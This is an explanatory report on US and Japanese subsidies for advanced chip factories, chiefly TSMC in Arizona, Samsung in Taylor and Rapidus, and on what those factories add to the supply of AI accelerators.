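# Government-backed chip factories in Japan and the United States and the supply of AI compute

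## How advanced chips are made and how governments subsidize the factories

Between 2022 and 2024, the governments of the United States and Japan committed tens of billions of dollars to companies that would build advanced chip factories in their countries. The recipients include TSMC of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced processors, Samsung of South Korea, and Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 that had never made a chip when it first received public money. Chip shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic had forced carmakers to halt production, and both governments worried about how much of the supply came from a few places in East Asia. AI then gave them another reason to subsidize factories, because the chips that train and run AI models are made in the same few factories.

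A chip factory performs one step in a long production chain. How much AI computing capacity it adds depends on the other steps, so this section covers the chain before the subsidies.

### From design to server

An AI accelerator is a chip package for training or running AI models. The best known are the data-center GPUs of NVIDIA, an American company that is "fabless", meaning it designs chips but owns no chip factory. Its engineers draw the circuits with specialized software, and most of the firms that sell that software, such as Cadence and Synopsys, are also American, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. The engineers also need a process design kit, a set of rules and models from the chip's manufacturer that describes what its process can reliably produce.

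The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips that other companies design. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as its foundries. Most fabrication at this level happens in Taiwan and South Korea. The foundry's factory, or fab, puts a silicon disc 300 millimeters across, called a wafer, through hundreds of steps. McKinsey Global Institute describes a repeating cycle in which lithography prints a pattern, then other machines deposit thin films, implant ions, heat the wafer, etch material away, clean the wafer and polish it flat.

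Fabs print the finest patterns using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines. Japan once hoped for a share of that business. According to *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025), the Japanese government paid for a large EUV cleanroom at Tsukuba, but Canon and Nikon eventually gave up on making EUV machines. Japanese makers of wafers, masks and light-sensitive coatings benefited more from the project, and the world's EUV fabs still buy from them.

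A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named with a number such as 4 nm or 2 nm. The number used to track the smallest feature on the chip, but it is now only a loose label. The research institute Epoch AI groups TSMC's "4 nm" processes with the 5 nm family and prices them accordingly in *Methodology*, the technical notes for its chip component data. Samsung's 2 nm process is arguably a renamed version of an earlier 3 nm one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. "Leading edge" means the newest nodes in volume production, which in late 2026 are roughly 3 nm and 2 nm. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators use a 4 nm process, so a fab can matter a lot for AI without running the newest process.

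Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges $16,000 to $20,000 for a 4 nm wafer and $17,000 to $22,000 for a 3 nm one. Each wafer produces dozens of usable accelerator dies, the individual pieces of silicon. The share of dies that work is called the yield. The foundry spends about the same on a wafer regardless of how many dies work, so yield largely determines the cost of a working chip. For illustration, if an $18,000 wafer has room for 60 dies, each working die costs $600 at a 50 percent yield and $375 at 80 percent.

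An accelerator combines a processor die with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. NVIDIA buys memory from the South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one closely connected unit. Virtually all high-end accelerators use TSMC's packaging technique, CoWoS, and the work can't start until the memory is available. A packaging failure can ruin both the processor and the memory, so output depends on the packaging yield as well as the fab's yield. Epoch AI assumes that a finished wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the accelerator ships, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron do the final assembly and testing. NVIDIA says its supply chain is mainly in Asia and is expanding in the United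 States and Latin America.

A new fab in Arizona or Hokkaido produces no AI accelerators unless someone also supplies memory and packaging, which were the scarce parts in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers, the ones that carry processors. These estimates suggest that an extra logic fab in 2025 would have done little for AI. That may have changed since then. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports a shortage of leading-edge foundry capacity as well, and attributes it to the shift toward AI.

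### Why so few companies are left

Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make leading-edge chips. According to Tom's Hardware, all three began 2 nm-class production in 2025: Samsung around midyear, Intel in November on development lines in Oregon, and TSMC in December.

Cost keeps most other companies out of advanced chipmaking. When the US government made its award to TSMC in 2024, the company planned to spend more than $65 billion on three fabs in Arizona. Intel's capital spending from 2021 through 2025 was well over $100 billion, according to Moor Insights & Strategy's *Intel's Leading-Edge Buildout Showcases What It Takes to Create a Modern Chip Foundry*, even though Intel cancelled some projects and slowed others.

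Money alone is not enough to make advanced chips. A new process usually starts with poor yield, which engineers improve by running wafers, finding out what went wrong and running more, so the company with the most orders gets the most practice. McKinsey Global Institute argues that entering early also has financial advantages. A producer that enters while a node is new collects premium prices, then has years of rising yield and busy production lines, and has written off much of its equipment by the time a latecomer opens. McKinsey based this analysis on older nodes, and its main cost model is a 28 nm fab, so the figures do not carry over to 2 nm, though the logic probably does. It suggests that a government hoping for a profitable fab should aim at the newest node, which is also where a beginner is most likely to fail.

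Customers cannot easily switch chip manufacturers, because a design drawn to TSMC's process design kit will not work in Samsung's fab. To switch, the designer has to lay out much of the chip again, test it again and accept the delay, and the new supplier's yield may be worse. Dataquest's *2nm era begins*, an article for investors, says customers choose their suppliers years before any revenue appears. The article gives little evidence for this, but the claim fits NVIDIA's reports that the company has paid premiums and deposits, signed long-term capacity commitments and seen lead times of more than 12 months.

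Chip designers also need to trust that a contract manufacturer won't copy their products. Japanese chipmakers used to take on contract work, but they asked for detailed knowledge of the products, and designers feared copying. TSMC's charter barred it from designing or selling chips under its own name, a restriction that Negrine and colleagues regard as a foundation of its rise. Samsung and Intel cannot offer the same assurance because both sell their own chips.

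### Who loses when a fab fails

A subsidized fab can fail because the builder stops halfway, the yield never gets high enough, or the fab works but no customers come. Who bears the loss depends on the form of the support, and above all on when the government provides the money.

A tax credit puts the least public money at risk during construction. The US credit applies to property that a company has placed in service, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *The CHIPS Are Down and Incentives Flow as Congress Attempts to Vitalize the U.S. Semiconductor Industry*. A company that abandons a half-built fab therefore gets little or nothing and bears the loss, but a company that finishes its fab earns the credit even if it then runs the fab half empty.

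Grants come earlier, though seldom all at once. Under the US program, which calls them direct funding, the government pays as the company reaches construction, production and commercial milestones. NIST's *TSMC Arizona* describes this arrangement for TSMC. If the company stops, it forgoes the remaining payments, and the public loses whatever it has already paid and cannot reclaim. Japan's fab grants work in a similar way. The industry ministry, METI, certifies a company's plan, and the research agency NEDO approves the grant. NEDO pays only after the company reports on its performance, and it covers up to half of the eligible cost, so the company and its other backers bear at least half of any loss. NEDO's figures show that payments lag well behind commitments. By the end of fiscal 2025, it had spent about 831 billion yen of the program's total budget of 2.17 trillion yen.

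The public loses money on a loan only if the borrower cannot repay, so lending to a large, profitable company is safer for taxpayers than lending to a start-up with one factory. A guarantee carries the same risk but requires no public money up front, because a private bank makes the loan and the state pays the bank if the borrower defaults. Rapidus hopes to raise more than 2 trillion yen in private loans, which the trade publication SemiMedia describes as government-guaranteed. In December 2025 METI (2025) confirmed that the state meant to support the borrowing, but the three big banks involved had so far signed only non-binding letters of intent. To the extent that the guarantee covers the loans, taxpayers will bear the risk of default that the banks normally would.

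State-commissioned research goes further, because the government orders the work, pays for it and owns what the money buys. Japan initially chose this route for Rapidus. METI's *Outline of Semiconductor Revitalization Strategy in Japan* (2024) lists the ministry's support for TSMC's Japanese fabs as capital spending and its support for Rapidus as research and development. NEDO therefore owned the Rapidus plant during construction, and DIGITIMES reported a plan to transfer the plant to Rapidus in exchange for new shares of equal value. If commissioned research fails, the state loses everything it spent except what it can recover by selling the building and machines.

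When a company fails, its shareholders are repaid only after its lenders. Japan has taken that risk too. Its Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) bought 100 billion yen of Rapidus shares in February 2026 and, as The Nation Thailand reported, another 150 billion yen in June. Unlike grants, shares let the public gain if the company prospers. Rapidus plans to list on the stock market in fiscal 2031, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Invest 100 B. Yen in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). The government also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto key decisions such as the appointment of directors. If Rapidus has to restructure, SemiMedia reports, the state will change the class of its holdings to keep more than two-thirds of the votes. That would help keep the technology in Japanese hands, but it would not recover the money.

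The formal terms may matter less than they seem to. When METI chose Rapidus for investment in November 2025, it called the project "a national endeavor that cannot afford to fail". After saying this publicly, the government will find it hard to abandon the project at a loss, even if the contracts allow it, and private lenders can see that too.

### The two programs and their reasons

METI sets Japan's chip strategy, and two agencies carry it out under laws that Parliament first wrote for other purposes, rather than under a single chip law. NEDO pays the fab grants under a law on 5G networks and commissioned the early Rapidus work from a fund for post-5G research. In 2025, Parliament amended a law on information processing to let IPA buy shares in a chipmaker, contribute facilities to it and guarantee its debts. The amendment came with a plan for more than 10 trillion yen of public support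 for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. Roughly 6 trillion of that is for subsidies and commissioned work and over 4 trillion is for financial support, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act for Partially Amending the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing*.

Japan's reasons for subsidizing chip factories have shifted over time. In *半導体・デジタル産業戦略について* (2023), a revision of its 2021 chip strategy, METI emphasized economic security, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Shanghai lockdown as proof that supply chains could break. NEDO says the fab grants aim to secure a stable supply of advanced chips and Japan's "strategic autonomy and indispensability", the latter meaning that other countries should need Japan. Japan's decline in the industry is another reason. Its companies held 48 percent of the world chip market in 1986 and less than 10 percent by 2023. By September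 2024, Nohara (2024), a senior METI official, argued that Japan must capture growing world demand and that generative AI in particular required advanced chips. The 2025 reform lists AI's need for computation first among its reasons. NEDO, however, judges its grants by a commercial target. It wants companies that make chips in Japan to reach combined chip-related sales of more than 15 trillion yen in 2030, and exports would count toward that target as fully as sales to Japanese data centers.

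Congress created the American subsidy program in a defense act that became law on January 1, 2021, and funded it through the CHIPS and Science Act, signed on August 9, 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) gives the total appropriation as $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for manufacturing incentives. Up to $6 billion of the incentive money could cover the cost of loans and loan guarantees, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). The Department of Commerce runs the program and negotiates each award.

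Lawmakers worried mainly about where chips were made. The US share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from about 36 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2020, and none of the most advanced capacity was in the country. A trade dispute, a natural disaster or a war in East Asia could cut off the supply. The Congressional Research Service also records concerns about China's state-led push into chips, jobs, and the Defense Department's reliance for over a decade on a single US-based foundry for secure leading-edge chips. Its 2023 report lists AI as one of several technologies that depend on chips. By the time of the TSMC award in late 2024, AI had become the most prominent of these, and NIST, the Commerce agency that houses the program, was presenting the Arizona fabs as a reliable domestic source of the chips behind the AI boom.

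Commerce funded packaging as well as fabs. NIST's *CHIPS Program Office Awards* lists up to $458 million for SK hynix to package high-bandwidth memory in Indiana and up to $407 million for Amkor, a packaging company, to build a plant in Arizona. These packaging steps were the bottleneck for AI chip production in 2025. Together, the two awards come to about an eighth of the $6.6 billion in direct funding that Commerce awarded TSMC for its Arizona fabs.

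## TSMC in Arizona

In 2020, TSMC chose Phoenix for its first advanced American fab, before Congress created the program that later subsidized it. The company planned to spend $12 billion, according to its page on the project. NIST reported that when the award came in 2024, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, thanked the US government for collaboration that had begun in early 2020. TSMC therefore probably never meant to pay for the whole fab itself.

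By December 2022, four months after President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, TSMC had more than tripled its planned investment, although the Commerce Department had not yet awarded it anything. TSMC (2022) announced that it had started building a second fab and that the two would cost about $40 billion. It planned to start making 4 nm chips at the first fab in 2024 and 3 nm chips at the second in 2026.

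### The award and what TSMC has collected

On April 8, 2024, Commerce and TSMC announced a nonbinding preliminary memorandum of terms. After examining the project in detail, Commerce made a final award on November 15 of up to $6.6 billion in direct funding and up to $5 billion in loans. TSMC planned to invest more than $65 billion in three fabs. The third would make 2 nm chips and also use A16, a later version of the 2 nm process that delivers power through the back of the wafer. This leaves more room for signal wiring on the front, which helps with large data-center chips.

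TSMC receives the full $6.6 billion only if it meets every construction, production and commercial milestone in the award. NIST does not give the amount tied to each milestone or define the commercial ones, so outsiders can't work out how much TSMC earned by, for example, finishing the shell of the second fab. Commerce makes the loans against money that TSMC has already invested in buildings and equipment.

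Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, said in January 2025 that the company had received a first $1.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024. NIST's account of the award doesn't give a total for payments since then. It lists the $5 billion loan as "available", which doesn't show that TSMC has borrowed any of it. The total grant paid by December 2026 is therefore between $1.5 billion and the $6.6 billion ceiling. It is unlikely to be near the ceiling, because the second fab has not started production and the third is years from doing so.

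As a condition of the funding, TSMC agreed not to buy back its own stock for five years, with some exceptions. It must also observe the program's national security guardrails, which limit how far recipients can expand advanced chipmaking in China. NIST lists a further $65 million for workforce training.

### From $65 billion to $265 billion

TSMC has since quadrupled its planned investment without a larger grant. It added $100 billion in March 2025, bringing the total to $165 billion, and another $100 billion in July 2026, bringing it to $265 billion. Not counting tax credits, direct funding has fallen from about 10 percent of the planned investment at the time of the 2024 award to about 2.5 percent now.

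The $165 billion plan has six fabs, two packaging plants and a research and development center. The July addition is vaguer. NIST announced four more facilities, bringing the combined total of fabs and packaging plants to 12. *Taiwan's chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion* (Chan, 2026) reports that TSMC will "likely" build four more fabs. TSMC says on its own page that it intends to build "several more" fabs for 2 nm and newer processes, as well as more packaging plants. If some of the four new facilities are packaging plants, Phoenix will have fewer than ten fabs.

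Commerce credited the July addition to the trade and investment agreement that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026. Wei gave investors another reason, strong demand from American customers over several years. TSMC's budget offers some support for his explanation, because the company raised its worldwide capital spending plan for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion on the same day, so it was going to build more somewhere. The agreement may have had more influence on where TSMC expanded than on whether it did.

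President Trump gave a third figure on December 4, 2026, when he joined Wei in Phoenix to break ground on the fifth fab. Wei told the audience that TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion, and Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. According to the Taiwanese news report *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (黃, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick twice said $265 billion in his speech at the ceremony before Trump leaned over and whispered "365".

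TSMC corrected the number the same day. *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (Coglianese, 2026) quotes the company's email to Reuters: "TSMC's official investment in Arizona remains US$265 billion." A spokesperson explained that Wei had meant the $100 billion already announced in July. TSMC told the *Arizona Republic* the same thing, 黃 reports. The White House still stood by $365 billion when Reuters asked, and repeated it in a December 5 release, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). The correct figure is $265 billion, which is TSMC's own number and matches what Commerce announced in July.

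TSMC has published no end date for its $265 billion Arizona plan. The company spent roughly $101 billion on capital projects worldwide over three years, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Significantly Higher Capex Over Next 3 Years* (2026). At the higher rate it plans for 2026, it would need more than four years to spend $265 billion even if it built only in Arizona, and it is also building in Taiwan and Japan. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reported in April, before the latest addition to the plan, that construction would run past 2030.

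### Delays and the labor dispute

The production dates in the 2024 award were later than those TSMC had given in 2022. In July 2023 the company delayed production at the first fab from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who knew how to install chipmaking equipment. It wanted to bring in experienced technicians from Taiwan. Arizona's construction unions objected, arguing that local workers could do the job and that TSMC was using the delay as an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign workers. In December 2023 the two sides reached an agreement that covered training and safety and allowed some foreign specialists. A month later TSMC delayed production at the second fab from 2026 to 2027 or 2028.

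These delays now look smaller. The first fab started volume production in late 2024, earlier than the revised date and just within the original one. In January 2026 Wei moved the second fab's start from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers had urged the company to hurry, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The second fab is now ahead of the schedule in the award, which has later dates because Commerce and TSMC wrote it after the delays. It is still at least half a year, and perhaps closer to two years, behind the schedule TSMC promised in 2022.

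### What the first fab makes

Only one of the Arizona fabs was making chips for sale in December 2026. It runs N4, one of TSMC's 4 nm processes. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators use the same process generation, and 黃 reports that the Phoenix campus makes wafers for them, so the fab already contributes to the supply of AI chips.

Newsday's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm as customers alongside NVIDIA. These customers are at different stages. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the Arizona fab in 2026, for products that include the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). AMD says it has "brought up and validated" its fifth-generation EPYC server processors in Phoenix, meaning that it has run the design on the new line and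 confirmed that the chips work. The statement doesn't show how many it is ordering.

Chip counts are a poor measure of a fab's output, as Apple's figure shows. In November 2024 NIST expected all three fabs together, at full capacity, to make "tens of millions" of leading-edge chips. Two years later Apple alone expects more than that from one fab. The most likely explanation is chip size, since a wafer holds hundreds of watch or phone chips but only dozens of accelerator dies. Apple's 100 million chips may therefore use far less of the fab's capacity than the number suggests. GeekRadar also points out that one device can contain several of them.

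The evidence on yield is encouraging but limited. NIST said in November 2024 that early yields at the first fab were on par with those at similar fabs in Taiwan. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* also calls them comparable. Neither source gives a percentage, and both NIST, which awarded the grant, and Phoenix, which hosts the fab, have reason to present it favorably. Still, a fab with poor yield would have trouble supplying Apple at this volume, and customers unhappy with the first line would be unlikely to press TSMC to open the second one sooner.

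TSMC employs 3,500 people in Arizona, the Associated Press reports. Under the award, TSMC was expected to create about 6,000 direct manufacturing jobs once all three fabs are running. It now employs a little over half that number, with one fab in production and a second receiving its equipment or about to.

### The fabs still to come

The award covers three fabs, and TSMC has begun work on two more. The dates in the second and third columns below come from NIST's award terms, and the last column is based on TSMC statements reported by GeekRadar, Phoenix Business Journal and Chan.

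| Fab | Node in the award | Production date in the award | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm and 5 nm | First half of 2025 | Volume production of 4 nm chips since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | 2028 | Structure complete; volume production planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and A16 | By the end of the decade | Under construction; same target |
| Fourth | Outside the award | None | Early construction under way by April 2026 |
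| Fifth | Outside the award | None | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026; no production date |
| Sixth | Outside the award | None | Planned |
| Up to four more | Outside the award | None | Intended, for 2 nm and newer processes |

A fab can still be years from supplying chips after its building is finished. TSMC completed the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025 but does not expect volume production until about two years later. Its engineers first have to install the equipment and tune the line until it makes working chips consistently. Customers then have to test their own designs on it.

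When the second fab opens, it will move Arizona forward one generation, to 3 nm production. In the award, NIST described 3 nm as the node then driving AI and high-performance computing. By late 2027, however, TSMC will have been making 2 nm chips elsewhere for well over a year, so Arizona will still be at least one generation behind.

TSMC broke ground on its third Arizona fab in the spring of 2025, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025). The only product named for Arizona's future 2 nm lines is AMD's sixth-generation EPYC processor. AMD already sells this generation and plans to make some of the processors in Arizona, but it has given no date. They are general-purpose server processors, which work alongside accelerators in AI data centers but do not replace them.

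Reports differ on the timing of the fourth, fifth and sixth fabs. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026), which relies on the market research firm TrendForce, said in January that the third through sixth fabs were scheduled to start production by 2030. That is hard to reconcile with Phoenix Business Journal's report three months later that construction would continue past 2030. The target is also demanding for the fifth fab, which broke ground in December 2026. The first fab took more than three years from the start of construction to volume production, and the second will take longer. At a similar pace, the fifth fab's first output would come in 2030 at the earliest.

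TSMC eventually expects to run A14, the generation after 2 nm, in Phoenix. The company plans to start A14 production in 2028, but that date is not specific to Arizona. AMD says it will use A14 there for unnamed future high-performance products. Electronics360 reports that TSMC bought a site for $197 million that could hold five or more additional fabs. In December, TSMC dedicated an expanded South Campus.

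### Packaging

TSMC has no packaging plant in Arizona yet, so accelerator wafers from its Phoenix fab have to be shipped elsewhere for packaging, mostly to Taiwan, where TSMC does most of its advanced packaging. A Blackwell chip "made in Arizona" therefore still depends on Taiwan for one of its last production steps.

The 2024 award did little to change this. The three facilities it covers are all wafer fabs. On packaging, TSMC committed only to support the development of US capacity "with its partners". NIST described this as a future opportunity for customers to buy chips made entirely on US soil. Amkor's subsidized plant, also in Arizona, is part of that effort. TSMC added its own packaging plants to the plan in March 2025, as part of a $100 billion expansion.

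TSMC confirmed in April 2026 that it had begun the initial stages of construction on the first of its two Arizona packaging plants, according to Phoenix Business Journal. Both plants will reportedly begin operating in 2028, according to Electronics360. GeekRadar notes that TSMC's December announcement did not specify which chips the plants will package or when. If they open in 2028, TSMC's first Arizona fab will have been making wafers for more than three years before the company can package any of them nearby.

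### The Texas proposal

TSMC is also considering a site in Texas. On November 23, 2026, it applied to the state for tax relief on a possible $22.6 billion campus of more than 3,200 acres in Brazos County, according to *台積電向德州遞租稅優惠申請 擬投資7100億設新晶圓廠* (謝, 2026), a report by Taiwan's public broadcaster. TSMC says that the project is not final and that it filed the application to be open with the local community while it evaluates the site.

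The filing describes a fab for 2 nm or more advanced chips that would start production in 2031. It budgets $14 billion for tools and equipment, most of it in 2030 (Downing, *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, 2026). The proposed subsidy is a local tax break, separate from the CHIPS award. The state estimates that TSMC would save $354.1 million in school operating taxes (GeekRadar, *Why a Texas school district has a say*, 2026), or about 1.6 percent of the planned investment. The Texas comptroller has recommended the application, and the College Station school district has scheduled a public hearing for December 10 (KXXV, *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive*, 2026).

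It is unclear whether the Texas money would be in addition to the $265 billion. TSMC told Reuters by email that this sum was its investment in Arizona, which suggests that Texas would be extra, but in July Commerce had presented it as TSMC's total for the United States. The application mainly affects the later stages of growth in Phoenix. Mencinger (2026) writes in *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings* that Arizona is "on the back burner" for additional expansions while the company looks at Texas.

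## Samsung in Taylor, Texas

Samsung pledged $17 billion in November 2021 for a fab in Taylor, a small city near Austin, according to KED Global's *US finalizes $4.7 bn chip subsidy for Samsung before Trump takes office* (2024). Congress had not yet funded any chip grants. Samsung started building in 2022 and planned to open the fab in the second half of 2024, according to Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026). In early December 2026, the fab had still not begun commercial production. Before then, Samsung for a time had a mostly finished building and a promise of federal money but no major customer.

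### Why the award shrank

On April 15, 2024, the Commerce Department and Samsung announced nonbinding preliminary terms for up to $6.4 billion in direct funding. The final award, on December 20, was for up to $4.745 billion, about a quarter less. The table compares the terms NIST published in April with those on its page for the final award, *Samsung Electronics (Texas)*.

| | Preliminary terms, April 2024 | Final award, December 2024 |
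|---|---|---|
| Direct funding | Up to $6.4 billion | Up to $4.745 billion |
| Samsung's planned investment | More than $40 billion | More than $37 billion |
| Fabs in Taylor | Two for production, one for research | Two for production, one for research |
| Nodes for production | 4 nm and 2 nm | 2 nm |
| Packaging plant in Taylor | Yes | No |
| Expansion of the older Austin site | Yes | Yes |
| Manufacturing jobs | More than 4,500 | More than 3,500 |

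In a brief explanation of the reduction, a Commerce spokesperson said the department had changed the award "to align with market conditions and the scope of the investment", according to Reuters' *US finalizes up to $6.75 billion in chips awards for Samsung* (2024). Samsung said it had partly revised its plans to make its investment more efficient, and declined to discuss its agreement with the department.

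Samsung's smaller investment accounts for most of the reduction in its award. Reuters reports that officials had put the April plan at roughly $45 billion, so Samsung had cut it by about 18 percent. A proportional cut would have left the award at about $5.3 billion. The remaining reduction of about half a billion dollars presumably has another cause, which may be the "market conditions" Commerce cited, but the department didn't say which conditions it meant.

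The main loss for AI was the packaging plant, where Samsung had planned to produce high-bandwidth memory and join memory to processors. These steps limited accelerator output in 2025. Samsung may still build the plant without federal help. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*, from August 2026, puts the cost of the full campus, including a packaging facility, at around $44 billion.

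The switch to 2 nm is harder to link to the smaller award, because Commerce did not mention it in its explanation and a newer node usually makes a fab more expensive to equip. The switch did make the project riskier, since Samsung did not start mass-producing 2 nm chips anywhere until 2025. Samsung has since found plenty of buyers for 4 nm, the node it dropped, and says its existing 4 nm lines are almost full, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026*.

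Reuters reported in 2024 that Samsung had put off deliveries of chipmaking equipment from ASML because it had no major customer for Taylor, according to Engadget's *Samsung's Texas chip plant is reportedly delayed due to lack of customers*. DatacenterDynamics mentions reports that Samsung also decided to withdraw staff from the site that year after repeated delays. Tom's Hardware notes that other reports blamed poor yield in the process the fab was supposed to run. Poor yield and a lack of orders reinforce each other. They probably led Samsung to shrink its plans and Commerce to reduce the award as a result, but Commerce never said so publicly.

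Commerce still had reasons to make the award. Secretary Gina Raimondo said it made the United States the only country with all five leading-edge chipmakers, a count that includes memory companies. Donald Trump, who had attacked the subsidies, was also due to take office a month later.

### A building without customers

Samsung held back the fab's launch even after the final award because it could not find enough customers, according to a Nikkei report that TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Delays Texas Fab Launch Amid Client Shortage* (2025) relayed in July. Construction was 91.8 percent complete in March 2025, according to company documents that Nikkei cited. TrendForce also cites a ZDNet report that Samsung feared losses if it invested heavily before securing demand for its 2 nm process.

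Most of a fab's cost may still lie ahead when its building is 92 percent complete, because the equipment can cost more than the building, as in TSMC's Brazos County proposal. Samsung could therefore save a lot of money by stopping when it did. But the delay hurt some of its suppliers, small companies that had to look for other work, Engadget reports. The city of Taylor also scaled back its incentives for the project.

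### The Tesla contract

In July 2025, the same month as the Nikkei report, Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips for Tesla through 2033. Preparations at Taylor then sped up, according to The Korea Times (2026). Samsung sent specialists in advanced processes to the site and later added mass-production staff. In April 2026, it held a ceremony for the arrival of equipment. Texas had contributed roughly $250 million in state incentives in September 2025, two months after the Tesla contract.

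EconoTimes and Tom's Hardware describe the contract as covering AI6, a future Tesla chip, while The Korea Times includes the earlier AI5 as well. Samsung plans to make both chips in Taylor. Tesla has split production of AI5 between Samsung and TSMC, and each will make a slightly different version. Asianet Newsable reports that in April 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said AI5 would go first to the company's Optimus robots and AI data centers. Some of Taylor's early output may therefore end up in data centers, though Tesla has given no quantities.

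Samsung's version of AI5 reached "tape-out" in July 2026, meaning engineers had finished the design and handed it over for manufacturing. A Samsung engineer announced this in a LinkedIn post that he later deleted, according to *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026). The post said Taylor would make the chip on Samsung's latest 2 nm process, which surprised observers who had expected an older process (Electrek, 2026). A prototype that Musk showed in April came from Korea, so it isn't evidence of how well the Texas line works.

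Tesla's $16.5 billion contract would not fill the fab by itself. Spread evenly over eight years, it comes to about $2 billion a year. At $20,000 a wafer, which is within the range Epoch AI estimates for TSMC's 3 nm process, that would buy about 100,000 wafers a year. Samsung's goal for Taylor is around 50,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 a year, so Tesla's order would use about a sixth of the planned capacity.

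Even so, the fab is reportedly fully booked. Wang (2026) reported this in September in *Samsung's Taylor fab reportedly fully booked before 2nm production begins*, and EconoTimes wrote on December 4 that Samsung had assigned all of the first fab's planned capacity. If so, Tesla may have ordered far more than the contract's stated value, other customers may have reserved capacity without announcing it, or "planned capacity" may mean a first stage smaller than the 50,000-wafer goal.

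No other AI chip designer has publicly confirmed an order for Taylor. EconoTimes reports that Samsung is discussing 2 nm orders with AMD. Broadcom's orders were only "potential" in October, according to *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026). Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung as a manufacturer, according to *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026). Nam mentions similar reports about Anthropic, which Samsung would not comment on. These companies have good reason to talk to Samsung while TSMC is short of 2 nm capacity, but the talks also help them negotiate with TSMC and may never lead to orders.

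### The fab in December 2026

Reports disagree about whether Taylor has started trial production, partly because "trial operations" can mean several things. In March 2026, SamMobile (2026) expected trial operations to start that month and described them as switching on and testing equipment, including EUV machines. By then, the city had given Samsung a temporary permit to occupy about 88,000 square feet of the fab. TrendForce's *Delay at Samsung’s Taylor Reportedly Slips Mass Production to 2027* (2026) cited a Korean newspaper whose sources said trial operations had already begun.

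*Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported on September 16 that production had started, but later reports contradict this. In late October, Samsung spokesperson Michele Glaze confirmed that the company expected the first fab to be fully operational by the end of the year. In November, Free Press Journal relayed a Korea Herald report that Samsung was still installing equipment and might start its trial run in mid-to-late December. Samsung has not confirmed a date. On December 4, EconoTimes still described the start of operations as a plan.

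The December account is more convincing because it is more recent and fits Samsung's own statements. The September report may refer to test wafers or work on individual machines. Either way, Taylor was not making chips in volume in early December 2026. Samsung plans full-scale production for early 2027, more than two years after the original opening date.

The first chips Taylor makes in volume will probably not be AI6. Electrek reports that problems with Samsung's 2 nm yield delayed that chip by roughly six months, to the fourth quarter of 2027 at the earliest. If Taylor reaches full production in early 2027 as planned, it will need to fill its lines with AI5 or with chips for customers Samsung has not named.

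In July 2026, Samsung said it would break ground on a second fab at the site by the end of the year and aim for mass production in 2030 (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to break ground on 2nd fab in Taylor*). Under the award, both fabs are to be operational by 2030, so this schedule leaves almost no room for delay.

### Samsung's 2 nm yield

Press reports put the yield of Samsung's 2 nm process between about 55 percent and just over 60 percent. *Samsung’s Texas Taylor Fab Nears Startup, to Begin Making Tesla Chips* (Kim and Lee, Korea Economic Daily, April 2026) reported that Samsung had recently raised the yield to about 60 percent. In July, Nam described a market assumption that it had passed 60 percent. On August 19, Tom's Hardware put it near 55 percent, which it considers too low for Samsung to run the process at a profit. These figures are too close together to show whether yield rose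 or fell over the summer.

The yield figures are for Samsung's Korean lines, since Taylor has not produced enough wafers for a meaningful yield figure. A new fab's yield does not automatically match that of an older fab running the same process.

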